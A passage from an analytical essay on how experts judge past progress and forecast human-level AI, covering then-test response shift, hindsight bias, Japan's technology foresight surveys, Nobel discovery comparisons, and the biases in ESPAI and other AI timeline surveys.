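| Recalibration | The standard for a given rating | She used to count a robot as able to fold laundry if it could fold one towel, and now expects it to manage a full basket |
| Reprioritisation | How much each part matters | Vacuuming counts for less once robots can do it |
| Reconceptualisation | What the thing itself is | "Household robotics" comes to mean the eight chores that suit robots |

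Response shift is therefore much the same thing as a moving baseline, but Howard and Hanson recommend opposite remedies. Howard wanted people to judge both ends of the period by their present standards, while Hanson wanted them to use the standards of twenty years ago. Howard's choice makes sense for a training course, because better standards are part of what the course teaches. A roboticist's present standards may also be better informed than her old ones, but they may also have risen because of the AI effect, and a then-test can't show whether they are better informed or merely stricter.

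### Attempts to tell them apart

A successful course is a poor test of the two theories, because somebody who exaggerates the benefit of every course will look accurate whenever a course works. This is why Conway and Ross's ineffective course is so informative. However, wishful thinking doesn't easily explain Howard's finding that reported improvement tracked the changes on the tapes. A general belief that training works should raise everybody's reported improvement by about the same amount.

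Nakonezny and Rodgers found that explaining what the points on a scale meant, and asking people about their knowledge, helped reduce the response shift. If clearer wording narrows the gap between the original and the backdated rating, some of that gap presumably came from people reading the scale differently.

Other evidence favours Ross. *Revisiting the Retrospective Pretest* (Hill and Betz, 2005) examined ratings by 100 participants in a family programme at 15 sites. The gap was larger on questions about socially desirable parenting, where parents might most want to have improved. But parents may also have learned the most about those things, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

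Studies conflict on how well people recall their first rating, a test that might help separate the explanations. Howard's students recalled theirs accurately on average, but Conway and Ross's students did not. Howard's students may have found it easier because they had just recorded their new opinion of their old selves on the then-test and could treat the original rating as a separate fact, but this is only a guess.

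Health researchers have run into the same problem. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* describes an attempt to correct older hospital patients' then-test answers for recall errors, and concludes that such errors probably affect retrospective reports by patients like these. But a change in a patient's standards can also affect what they recall having said, so the correction may remove some of the response shift as well.

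The then-test also assumes that people think about the past and the present in the same way if they rate them a few minutes apart. In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, cancer patients thought aloud as they answered before and after radiotherapy. Their reasoning generally differed more between the two ratings they gave after treatment, one of the past and one of the present, than between the ratings of their current state before and after it. A study of knee-surgery patients, *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, states that no valid method yet separates a change in people's standards from faulty recall, so it ignored differences of less than a tenth of the scale.

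Both effects are probably real, and which is larger depends on the circumstances. The evidence for the then-test is strongest when people learn a skill they had not understood and someone else confirms that they improved. It is weakest when people expect progress and nobody has measured any. *Back to the future* (2020), a commentary on the method, calls the existence of response-shift bias undisputed but adds that the bias doesn't always occur.

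### Remembering a forecast

Experts asked about progress also recall what they once expected, and *hindsight bias* can distort that memory. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), which reviews a literature of more than 800 scholarly works, defines it as judging an event more predictable after learning of it than before.

The classic test of remembered forecasts used President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974; journal article 1975) asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of a visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Soviet authorities arresting a group of Jews who tried to speak to him. Between two weeks and about eight months later, just under 120 of the students were unexpectedly asked to recall or reconstruct their original probabilities. They then marked which events they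 believed had happened.

For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57% mostly remembered giving lower ones. In Fischhoff and Beyth's linear fits to the median answers, an original estimate of 30% was remembered as about 65% if students believed the event had happened and 26% if they believed it had not.

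For events that had happened, the bias appeared in 67% of students who tried to recall their forecasts after two weeks and in 84% of those who tried after several months. The two groups were separate classes, and the difference between them was only borderline significant, so these figures give no basis for estimating the bias after twenty years.

Writing down a forecast without looking at it again did not seem to reduce the bias. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked 64 students who had made no predictions what they would have predicted before the trips. When compared with the typical forecasts of those who had made predictions, their answers showed the same bias about as often. An expert who never wrote down her expectations in 1993 is in the same position as these students.

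People can still reasonably conclude that something was likelier than it seemed. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue, and putting each one back. If the first four are two red and two blue and the fifth is blue, the estimated share of blue balls should go up. Similarly, the success of language models may be a good reason to think that translation was always easier than it looked, but an expert who only now thinks so would be wrong to remember having thought so in 1993.

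This mistake matters for forecasts because it makes people forget past surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that this gives them less reason to improve how they predict. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence applied the finding to professional analysts and remarked that they rarely appear "very surprised" by the events they follow. A researcher who feels that her field's last twenty years went roughly as expected will probably trust her sense of how fast the next twenty will go.

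### From a few months to twenty years

Because small percentages give such unstable dates, a slight error about the starting point can move the forecast for a slow field by centuries. Suppose a field rose from 20 to 24 in twenty years, on a scale where human level is 100. An expert could correctly place the field at 24 today and still produce an error that large by misremembering where it started.

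| Remembered starting level | Fraction covered | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11% | 169 |
| 20 (correct) | 5% | 380 |
| 22 | 3% | 760 |

In a field that had risen from 20 to 60, misremembering the start as 15 would shorten the estimated wait only from 20 years to 18. The same error has a larger effect in slow fields, which most of Hanson's respondents were describing.

We can't tell from the experiments which way a senior expert will err. Someone who has spent twenty years in a field has a reason to believe the effort achieved something, and may remember the early days as more primitive than they were. That would make human-level AI seem closer. Hindsight could have the opposite effect by making a problem that researchers have since solved seem to have been nearly solved at the start.

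The experiments also differ from an expert survey in important ways. In most of them, people judged themselves over weeks or months, and their stake in their own improvement may distort memory more than an expert's stake in the progress of speech recognition does. Participants also usually gave a first rating, which can influence later ones. *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (Sprangers and Hoogstraten, 1989) found a clear effect of the first rating among 37 hospital employees in a communication course. Hanson's experts gave no first rating that could influence them, but this also left nothing to check their answers against.

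The closest parallel is a study that uses the then-test alone. In *Flourishing during stages of substance use recovery among members of The Phoenix*, members of an American community for people in recovery rated how they had felt when they joined and how they felt now. The researchers acknowledge that faulty recall may have affected the answers, but they could see both ratings. A fractional-progress question instead asks for a direct judgement of how much has changed, which Meyer, Richter and Raspe (2013) call reported change in *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings*. When Cardie answered 20%, she didn't have to say where she thought language research had stood in 1993, so nobody can tell whether she had remembered it correctly.

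An expert recalling the language programs of 1993 can check published descriptions, examples and test results, whereas students have no record of how well they used to study. These sources can correct her memory of what the programs did, but they are less help with how impressive the programs seemed at the time or how much work people thought was left.

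## Experts judging past progress in other fields: Japan's technology surveys and Nobel discoveries

Hanson's experts had no list from twenty years earlier to check their answers against. Japan has compiled such lists for all of science and technology since 1971. Roughly every five years, the government surveys experts about when particular developments will happen, and other experts later check which ones did. In 2018, physicists, chemists and life scientists judged past progress differently, by choosing the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries.

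### Dating the future in two rounds

The 1971 survey consisted of 644 short statements, called topics. One described a worldwide computer network for booking transport and hotels, which the experts expected by 1980. Respondents rate each topic's importance and say when in the next thirty years they expect it. They then see a summary of everyone's answers and reply again. The median date becomes the forecast. This is a version of the Delphi method, which repeats a questionnaire to bring opinions closer together.

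According to NISTEP's *The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992), the list had grown to 1,149 topics by 1991, and the number of respondents ranged from 1,316 to 2,482 over the first five surveys. (NISTEP, the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, took over the work with the 1991 survey.)

The second round has a modest effect. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that it moved the date of about 20% of topics back by two or three years and narrowed the spread of answers for about half. But answers that agree more aren't necessarily more accurate, since respondents learn only what the others think between rounds. Only people who answered the first round can take part in the second, according to NISTEP's call for participants in the twelfth survey (第12回科学技術予測調査, 2024), so the second round can't correct for anyone missing from the first.

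A median can also hide a well-informed minority. In the 1996 survey, the median date for cloning livestock from an ordinary body cell was 2015. Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, shortly after the experts had answered. The experts surveyed in 1971 had come much closer, expecting a similar technique by 2000. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) treats this failure to anticipate breakthroughs as a typical weakness of the method.

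### What "partly" is worth

NISTEP first checked the old forecasts in the 1991 survey. It looked at 530 of the 1971 topics and reported that 64% had come true fully or partly. In 1996 it checked the 1971 topics again and added those from 1976. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) gives the full results.

| Verdict in 1996 | Topics from 1971 | Topics from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully realised | 151 (26%) | 114 (21%) |
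| Partly realised | 225 (38%) | 232 (42%) |
| Not realised | 212 (36%) | 203 (37%) |
| Total judged | 588 | 549 |

The success rate for 1971 is therefore 26% if only fully realized topics count, or 64% if partly realized ones count too. NISTEP left out topics with forecast dates after 1996 unless they had already come true. This could raise the success rate, but it made little difference here, since the rates among the 1971 topics due by 1995 were about the same. Counting all 644 topics would lower the rates to 23% and 58%, but it would treat some topics as failures before their forecast dates had passed.

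If the median dates the experts gave in 1971 had been well calibrated, about half of the topics should have come true by their forecast dates, and somewhat more by 1996, since most had been due for at least six years. By that standard, the experts were far too optimistic if only fully realized topics count, but about right if partly realized ones count too.

In *Results of the Sixth Technology Forecast Survey*, Kuwahara, Suzuki and colleagues list three grounds for judging a topic "partly realised". The topic might have several aspects, of which only some had come true. Part of a requirement might have been met. Or the wording might contain an expression that nobody had defined in numbers, so that its realisation was "open to interpretation". This last ground puts topics that nobody can judge in the same category as those that are half finished.

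Including partly realised topics raises the success rate much more in some fields than in others. Among the five broad divisions in the 1971 survey, health and medical care ranked fourth when only fully realised topics were counted, with 19%, but first when partly realised ones were included, with 82%. Information technology and its uses ranked first on full realisation, with 34%, but rose to only 65% with partly realised topics included. All twelve topics about the organisation of medical care had come true at least partly, but only three had come true fully.

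We can also treat the 1971 list as the goal in a fractional-progress question. The experts of 1971 fixed the 644 topics in advance, and by 1996 Japan had 25 years of progress to measure. The usual formula then gives these waits:

| How much a partly realised topic counts | Share of the list covered by 1996 | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 82 |
| Half | 41% | 36 |
| In full | 58% | 18 |

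The same judges' verdicts give completion dates for the list ranging from 2014 to 2078, but it will probably never be complete. Yokoo reports that when panels reassessed the topics of the first five surveys in 2009, they judged about 70% to be fully or partly realised. Topics tended to move from partly to fully realised over time, but the remaining 30% did not shrink, because those topics had proved too hard or had stopped mattering. A fixed definition prevents the goal from moving, but it also retains aims that nobody wants any more, so progress towards it can stall well short of 100% even in a healthy field.

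### Fewer complete successes

The share of fully realised topics has fallen steeply from one survey to the next. The figures below show realisation rates about twenty years after each survey. They come from a chart in *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of realisation rates by the Institute for Future Technology (未来工学研究所), which helps to run the surveys. I have corrected the 1976 row using NISTEP's table, because the chart gives 63% as "partly" realised when that is the total for fully and partly realised topics.

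| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1976 | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1986 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1991 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The last three rows could contain the same mistake, but their totals of around 70% fit Yokoo's overall figure, so they are probably right.

Changes in the topics could account for much of the fall, so it doesn't necessarily show that forecasters got worse or that technology slowed down. Short-term forecasts made up 24% of the topics in 1971 but fewer than 2% in 1991. The later surveys also included more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which depends on prices, laws and habits as well as on research. The institute notes that such topics are hard to judge and are often rated "partly".

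The judgments of partial success are also somewhat doubtful. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the 1991 survey that were realised more than five years early, all of them only partly. One was artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought process, which the experts had expected in 2017 and the panels considered partly achieved by the end of 2009. Another was that humanity would help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance through cleaner energy and less waste heat. Greenhouse gases were still building up in 2009, so the panels must have counted early efforts as partial success.

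Nine of the thirteen topics on the list were in life science or medicine, and Yokoo warns that experts may too readily assume that advances in these fields take a long time. She may be right, and Dolly is a good example. But if a topic counts as partly realised once a start has been made, many long-range forecasts will seem to have come true early.

### When the wording ages

Some topics remain easy to judge decades later. The experts of 1991 expected an HIV vaccine by 2003, and because such a vaccine either exists or doesn't, the panels in 2009 had no trouble recording a failure. The hotel-booking network also remained easy to judge, because the experts of 1971 described what it would do without saying how, so they didn't need to name the Internet, which they could not have done.

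Topics that named a particular technology did worse. In 1991 the experts expected Japan's ISDN, a digital telephone network, to connect automatically with almost every country by 2004. The panels marked this as unrealised because an alternative had arrived, although people in Japan could by then exchange data with most of the world over the Internet. The arrival of an alternative was the reason for about 30% of the unrealised communications topics from the 1986 and 1991 surveys, according to *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾, 2010), the Japanese original of Yokoo's article. The panels instead blamed low demand for the failure of electronic newspapers, which the experts of 1986 had imagined arriving by satellite or television signal, scrambled to keep out non-subscribers. But many people did want news on a screen, and they got it from websites.

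Loose wording can just as easily make a forecast count as a success. In 1976 the experts expected technology for translating English documents by 1999, and the 1996 assessment lists it among the topics that came true early. But a year later Kay still thought good automatic translation was unrealistic. Both judgements are defensible, because the topic didn't specify how good the translations had to be. Another early success was a 1971 topic about fertilisation outside the body, growing a fetus outside the body, "or artificial womb". IVF clinics had achieved the first of these, which was enough because the topic said "or".

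The surveys' organisers kept revising the topics between rounds, and the history of solar cells shows how this changed the goal.

| Survey | What the topic required | Expected | Outcome by 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Materials that convert over 20% of sunlight | 1984 | Realised |
| 1976 | The same, at a thousandth of the price or less | 1995 | Not marked as realised |
| 1982 | Practical amorphous-silicon cells above 8% | 1990 | Realised |
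| 1986 and 1991 | Practical large-area amorphous-silicon cells above 20% | 1998, then 2004 | Not realised |

In 2009 the organisers dropped the requirement for amorphous silicon and asked about cheap, large, thin-film cells of any material. In each new version of the survey, the goal still looked about ten or fifteen years away, although researchers had reached the 1971 goal long ago. The 1971 goal was also easier, since it required a material rather than a product.

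By contrast, the goal of preventing cancer metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other parts of the body, barely changed between surveys. Its expected date moved from 1993 in the 1976 survey to 2007 or later in the 1991 survey, and then to 2023 for the technique and 2032 for general use. The experts were too optimistic, which can be seen only when the wording stays stable.

A service that experts consider realised can also reappear later as an unfinished goal. The panels considered Japan's emergency medical system, a survey topic since 1971, largely realised. But the system had become inadequate as society changed, and the 2009 survey asked about one that could correct regional differences in emergency care, which the experts expected in 2021.

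### The people who decided

The judges in 1996 were mostly members of the subcommittees the institute had set up to write topics for the new survey. In 2009, twelve panels from that year's survey divided the work and decided each verdict by discussion. These judges knew their fields, but they were also helping to run the survey whose record they were judging, and may have wanted it to do well. Joint decisions also don't show how often two experts working alone would have disagreed, which would be very useful to know for the "partly" category.

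A later reassessment, 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), relied more on evidence. The institute's staff first searched press releases and news reports for signs that a topic had come true. They sent the topics they couldn't settle to NISTEP's network of experts, and specialists in each field reviewed the results. About 70% of the 1,596 topics, which came from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, had come true fully or partly. That is similar to the earlier result, but the two are not directly comparable, because the only topics included from the 1991 survey were ones that earlier judges had called unrealised.

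None of this tests the predicted dates very well. The 2009 panels did not compare the expected year with the actual year, because it is often hard to say when something happened. They could say that a topic forecast for 1987 had come true by 2009, but that is a much weaker success than coming true in 1987.

### Nobel discoveries in pairs

The entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen surveyed scientists to find out whether science still produces discoveries as important as it used to. They asked the scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields. The survey covered physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine. In an example quoted by Nanopolitan (2018), a physicist has to decide whether the discovery of the neutron or some other prizewinning result contributed more to scientific understanding. Collison and Nielsen published the survey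 in The Atlantic in November 2018, and the blog Marginal Revolution printed an extract as *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018).

This format is called *paired comparison*. Respondents only choose which of two things is ahead, but many such choices together produce a ranking. Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, explains that each decade's score is the probability that respondents would choose a discovery from that decade over one from another decade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that discoveries from the 1920s appear in 200 such pairs and are chosen in 130. The 1920s would then score 65%, where 50% is average.

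A statistician can also estimate a strength for each decade. In the Bradley–Terry model, a decade of strength *p* beats one of strength *q* in *p*/(*p* + *q*) of their pairs. If the 1920s beat the 1950s 60% of the time, and the 1950s beat the 1980s 67% of the time, strengths of 3, 2 and 1 fit both results. The model predicts that the 1920s will beat the 1980s 75% of the time. If physicists choose the 1920s in only half of those pairs, a single scale of importance doesn't describe their judgements, a problem that direct ratings would have hidden.

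In a paired comparison, both discoveries already exist, so respondents don't have to guess how much work remains, which is the hardest part of a fractional-progress question. The answers therefore can't show how close a field is to its goal. One decade's score can rise only if another's falls, so a low score for the 1980s would not mean that physics had nearly stopped or nearly finished. The scores also measure the importance of the typical prizewinning discovery, so a decade with many important discoveries doesn't score higher for having more of them.

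The physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape, highest, and the scores broadly declined after that. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century scored higher than those from the first, but *Science is getting harder* finds no obvious trend within the second half.

Collison and Nielsen argued that progress is barely keeping pace with the past despite vast increases in the time and money spent on research. The comparisons support only the first part of that claim. A flat line in chemistry looks like a decline only when divided by the growing number of chemists, which has to come from other data.

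### Whether the old discoveries really were better

The respondents could only compare discoveries that Nobel committees had already chosen. A committee gives a prize almost every year, in strong periods and weak ones, and it can pass over weak years to reward work from decades earlier. This should make the decades look more alike than they were. This selection effect can't easily explain the decline in physics, unless committees became worse at recognising important physics.

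Recent work has also had less time to prove itself. Collison and Nielsen partly addressed this by ending their graph with the 1980s. They said that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize, too few for a good estimate. But they considered the shortage "itself suggestive". In a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), they pointed out that committees had passed over the 1990s and 2000s in favor of earlier work more strongly than any other decades.

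UnHerd, which describes the count as referring to physics, mentions the less worrying possibility that the committees now wait longer before judging a discovery. Clancy's figures show that recognition has slowed, with the share of awards going to papers from the previous twenty years falling from about 90% before the 1970s to closer to 50% by 2015. Slower recognition and weaker discoveries would both leave few recent prizes, so we can't tell from the shortage alone whether discoveries have become weaker.

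The count of three also seems too low. It would fit the 1990s alone, but physicists had also won prizes for isolating graphene in 2004 and detecting gravitational waves in 2015. Since the article appeared, the committee has honoured the 1995 discovery of a planet orbiting a Sun-like star and observations of the massive object at the centre of our galaxy, which began in the 1990s. At least some of the shortage was therefore due to delayed recognition. Delay doesn't explain the ratings of the 1970s and 1980s, though, because physicists in 2018 had had thirty years or more to appreciate discoveries from those decades and still rated them below those of the quantum era.

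The physicists may have rated newer discoveries lower because older ones are more famous. Clancy's sample pair is the Compton effect, which won in 1927 and helped show that light behaves like particles, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. The Compton effect is standard in physics textbooks. Giant magnetoresistance made much denser hard disks possible, but a physicist in another specialty may know little about it. Older results also gain importance as others build on them. The discovery of the neutron, for example, matters partly because of the nuclear physics that followed. Even a fair judge would therefore find it difficult to separate age from importance.

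Chemists and medical researchers, unlike physicists, preferred discoveries from the second half of the century, which suggests that scientists don't generally revere old discoveries. Reverence for the past may still explain some of the result in physics, whose students learn the story of Einstein, Bohr and Heisenberg early on. But it would have to be particular to physics, and the simpler explanation is that the quantum era really was exceptional.

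### Does looking back flatter recent work?

The Japanese judges decided whether a fixed statement had come true, and the scientists decided which of two achievements mattered more. Neither task relied much on the kind of remembered starting point that caused problems in the psychology experiments. The judges had the old statement in front of them, and the physicists in 2018 did not need to remember what it was like to work in 1925.

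Neither case supports the idea that experts looking back favour recent work. The physicists favoured older discoveries. The chemists and medical researchers preferred later discoveries to those made before 1950, but they didn't prefer discoveries from the 1980s to those from the 1950s, as they would have if they simply favoured recent work. The Japanese panels didn't compare periods, and their falling share of complete successes has too many other possible explanations to be evidence for or against the idea.

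The panels seem to have been lenient, though, wherever the wording allowed. The same leniency would raise answers to a fractional-progress question. Vera, for example, might count a robot that folds one towel as having partly learned to do the laundry. The physicists' preference would lower answers, because an expert who thinks the great advances came before the starting date will judge that only a small share of the distance has been covered since. Hanson's remark about Pearl's book, which came out just before his twenty-year period began, hints at this.

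## Asking researchers for dates: the surveys of 2012 to 2024

Most surveys of AI researchers ask by what year the respondent thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI, or something close to it, and ask nothing about the past. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 such surveys, the first from 1972. The table compares five of them, starting with the one in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016).

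| Survey | Respondents | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
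| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 |

All five surveys ask about HLMI, but they define it differently. Grace and colleagues knew in 2016 that their definition was harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's and should produce later dates, and it did. Zhang and colleagues then used an easier definition, but when they averaged both sets of answers in the same way, the date hardly changed, from 2058 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in their own. Perhaps respondents pay little attention to the definition, or perhaps by 2019 they expected slower progress and the easier definition offset this. Zhang and colleagues also asked people who had answered in 2016 about the original definition again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. This fits the explanation that respondents expected slower progress, but with so few people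 the change could be chance.

Müller and Bostrom's early date is also partly due to their choice of respondents. They wrote to participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and its median date was 2040. The medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050, so the overall figure mainly reflects the AGI group's answers.

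### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The ESPAI date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also added four publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences gave almost the same HLMI date as those from the new venues.

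The dates for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved much less. For the 32 tasks included in both surveys, the dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If respondents had shortened every wait in the same proportion as the wait for HLMI, a task they had expected in 2031 would have moved more than two years earlier. The chatbots may have changed researchers' general sense of how close human-level AI was more than they changed estimates for particular tasks.

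AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", and AI Impacts' page still had the same words in June 2026. The newest published ESPAI forecasts are therefore from 2023. Sandle (2026) describes a more recent survey of AI researchers in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, but its main finding is about policy. More than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% had said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, but the questions are too different to measure a change in opinion.

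### The same question in different words

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by wording that should make no logical difference. ESPAI tests for one by asking about every date in two ways. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and say in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others get fixed years and say how likely HLMI is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

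In 2023 the median respondent asked for the number of years to a 50% chance answered 20. The median respondent asked for the chance within a fixed number of years gave only 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40. These raw figures come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data. After fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues got 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, with fixed probabilities shortening the forecast wait by 57%.

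Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The resulting date of 2047 combines the answers of one group that expected HLMI around 2040 and another that expected it around 2057.

The other framing effect is much larger. AI Impacts asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. They had to say when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. In 2023 the even-chance date for this was 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI.

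In each of the three published rounds, respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task more than sixty years before they expected all occupations to be automatable. These forecasts are inconsistent. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task can already do it. The inconsistency appears even for single occupations. In 2016 respondents expected machines to outperform people at all tasks in 45 years, but the estimates for automating the job of AI researcher were 80 years among people who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America.

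In their preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons why the dates for HLMI and full automation differed. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of adoption instead of feasibility, despite instructions not to, or may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Respondents also gave a date for full automation only after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and naming a job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

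That last step seems a likely cause, because it makes people picture the hardest case before they answer. Respondents most often named "computer and mathematical" work, which is their own. Hanson argued that long experience makes people aware of unsolved problems. These answers suggest that it may also make them think their own problems are the hardest.

### From three answers to one date

Nobody in the survey said 2047. The analysts calculate it from everyone's answers, three per person. Take a respondent who gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The analysts draw a smooth curve, F₁(t), for the probability that HLMI has arrived t years from now, choosing from a family called gamma distributions the one that comes closest to the three points. They do the same for each of the n respondents and then average the curves:

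F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Adamczewski checked how much each step matters. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Although this seriously misrepresents that person's view, the combined result barely changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through every point.

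The averaging method matters more. Suppose five researchers give the chance of HLMI by 2040 as 0%, 1%, 2%, 40% and 90%. The mean is about 27% and the median is 2%. The real answers are similarly lopsided, so the mean gives more probability to the near future, while the median produces a steeper curve that starts later and finishes sooner. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

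His largest change was to combine the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, because he considered the two questions to be different wordings of the same one.

| Method (2023 data) | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation for occupations gives 2110 instead of the published 2116.)

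Adamczewski worried that publishing two dates lets readers choose the one they like. Of the 20 articles he looked at that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only the date for tasks. This is a good reason to show both dates together, but a weaker reason to merge them. If people gave late dates for occupations because they were thinking of adoption, the merged date of 2073 mixes answers to two different questions.

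He also changed how the charts show disagreement, which may be the most useful part of the reanalysis. The narrow band around the average curve in earlier charts showed how precisely the survey had measured the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. In fact, a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

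These problems don't undermine the shift between 2022 and 2023. Both rounds used the same framings and averaging, so a bias from either method would have affected both dates in much the same way. The surveys are better evidence that researchers changed their minds than of when HLMI will arrive.

### The people who didn't answer

Müller and Bostrom's invitation asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused. He had been criticising AI since the 1960s and had given a keynote talk at one of the conferences whose participants they surveyed. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote. He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's past failures.

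Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their average dates, so they would have excluded Dreyfus if he had replied and answered "never". This hardly affects the date for an even chance, since only seven people said never. For a 90% chance, 28 did, and including them would have made the median later than 2075. In 2023 AI Impacts avoided the problem by entering "never" as a hundred million years.

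Most of the people invited did not respond. To find out what they thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from two of the groups and urged them by email to answer. Three did. One, from the philosophy conference, gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI that was 55 years later than the group's median. The other two, from the most-cited authors, gave dates about 25 years earlier than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect HLMI later. But three answers could hardly have provided such support, and the 25 people who still did not answer may have had different views from the three who did.

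ESPAI had a lower response rate in 2023 (15%) than Müller and Bostrom's survey (31%). Critics argue that people who worry about AI are more likely to answer such a survey, and that researchers have no sound basis for predicting the future of AI.

Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people. Another large survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. These comparisons answer the complaint that the survey was badly run, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be heavily biased. When 85% of the people contacted don't respond, the median answer for the whole group could in principle be almost anything.

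Her other replies therefore matter more, because they concern why people took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", whereas Müller and Bostrom had told people that the results would go into a book called *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts tested payment on two small groups in 2023, found that $50 raised the response rate substantially, then offered it to everyone. People who answer for $50 are less likely to be answering out of conviction. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey, so few people quit because they disliked the questions. Only 7.6% said they had previously given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive.

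AI Impacts also looked up public information on 589 non-respondents and 369 respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a rough correction for the lower response rate in Asia would make the expected date less than a year earlier.

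A comparison like this can't detect a difference in opinion between two people with similar careers, even if one of them finds the whole subject silly. In 2024, AI Impacts tried asking people directly why they declined, by adding a link for those who didn't want to take part. Tens of thousands of people received the link and 12 used it. Two of the 12 gave as one of their reasons that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Grace suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the extra respondents give different dates.

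Grace largely agrees with the critics who doubt that researchers can predict AI. She considers the forecasts rough and unreliable, and points out that they differ so widely that most individual experts must be far off. She still defends the surveys, because every policy on AI already depends on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

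Under-representing senior researchers is a much less serious problem when a survey asks for dates than when it asks how far the field has progressed. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were under-represented in 2023, but neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on the date people gave for HLMI, so a survey that misses senior people can still get roughly the right average date. The same gap in the sample would distort the result of a fractional-progress question, because junior and senior researchers' answers imply very different waits.

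### Dates compared with distances

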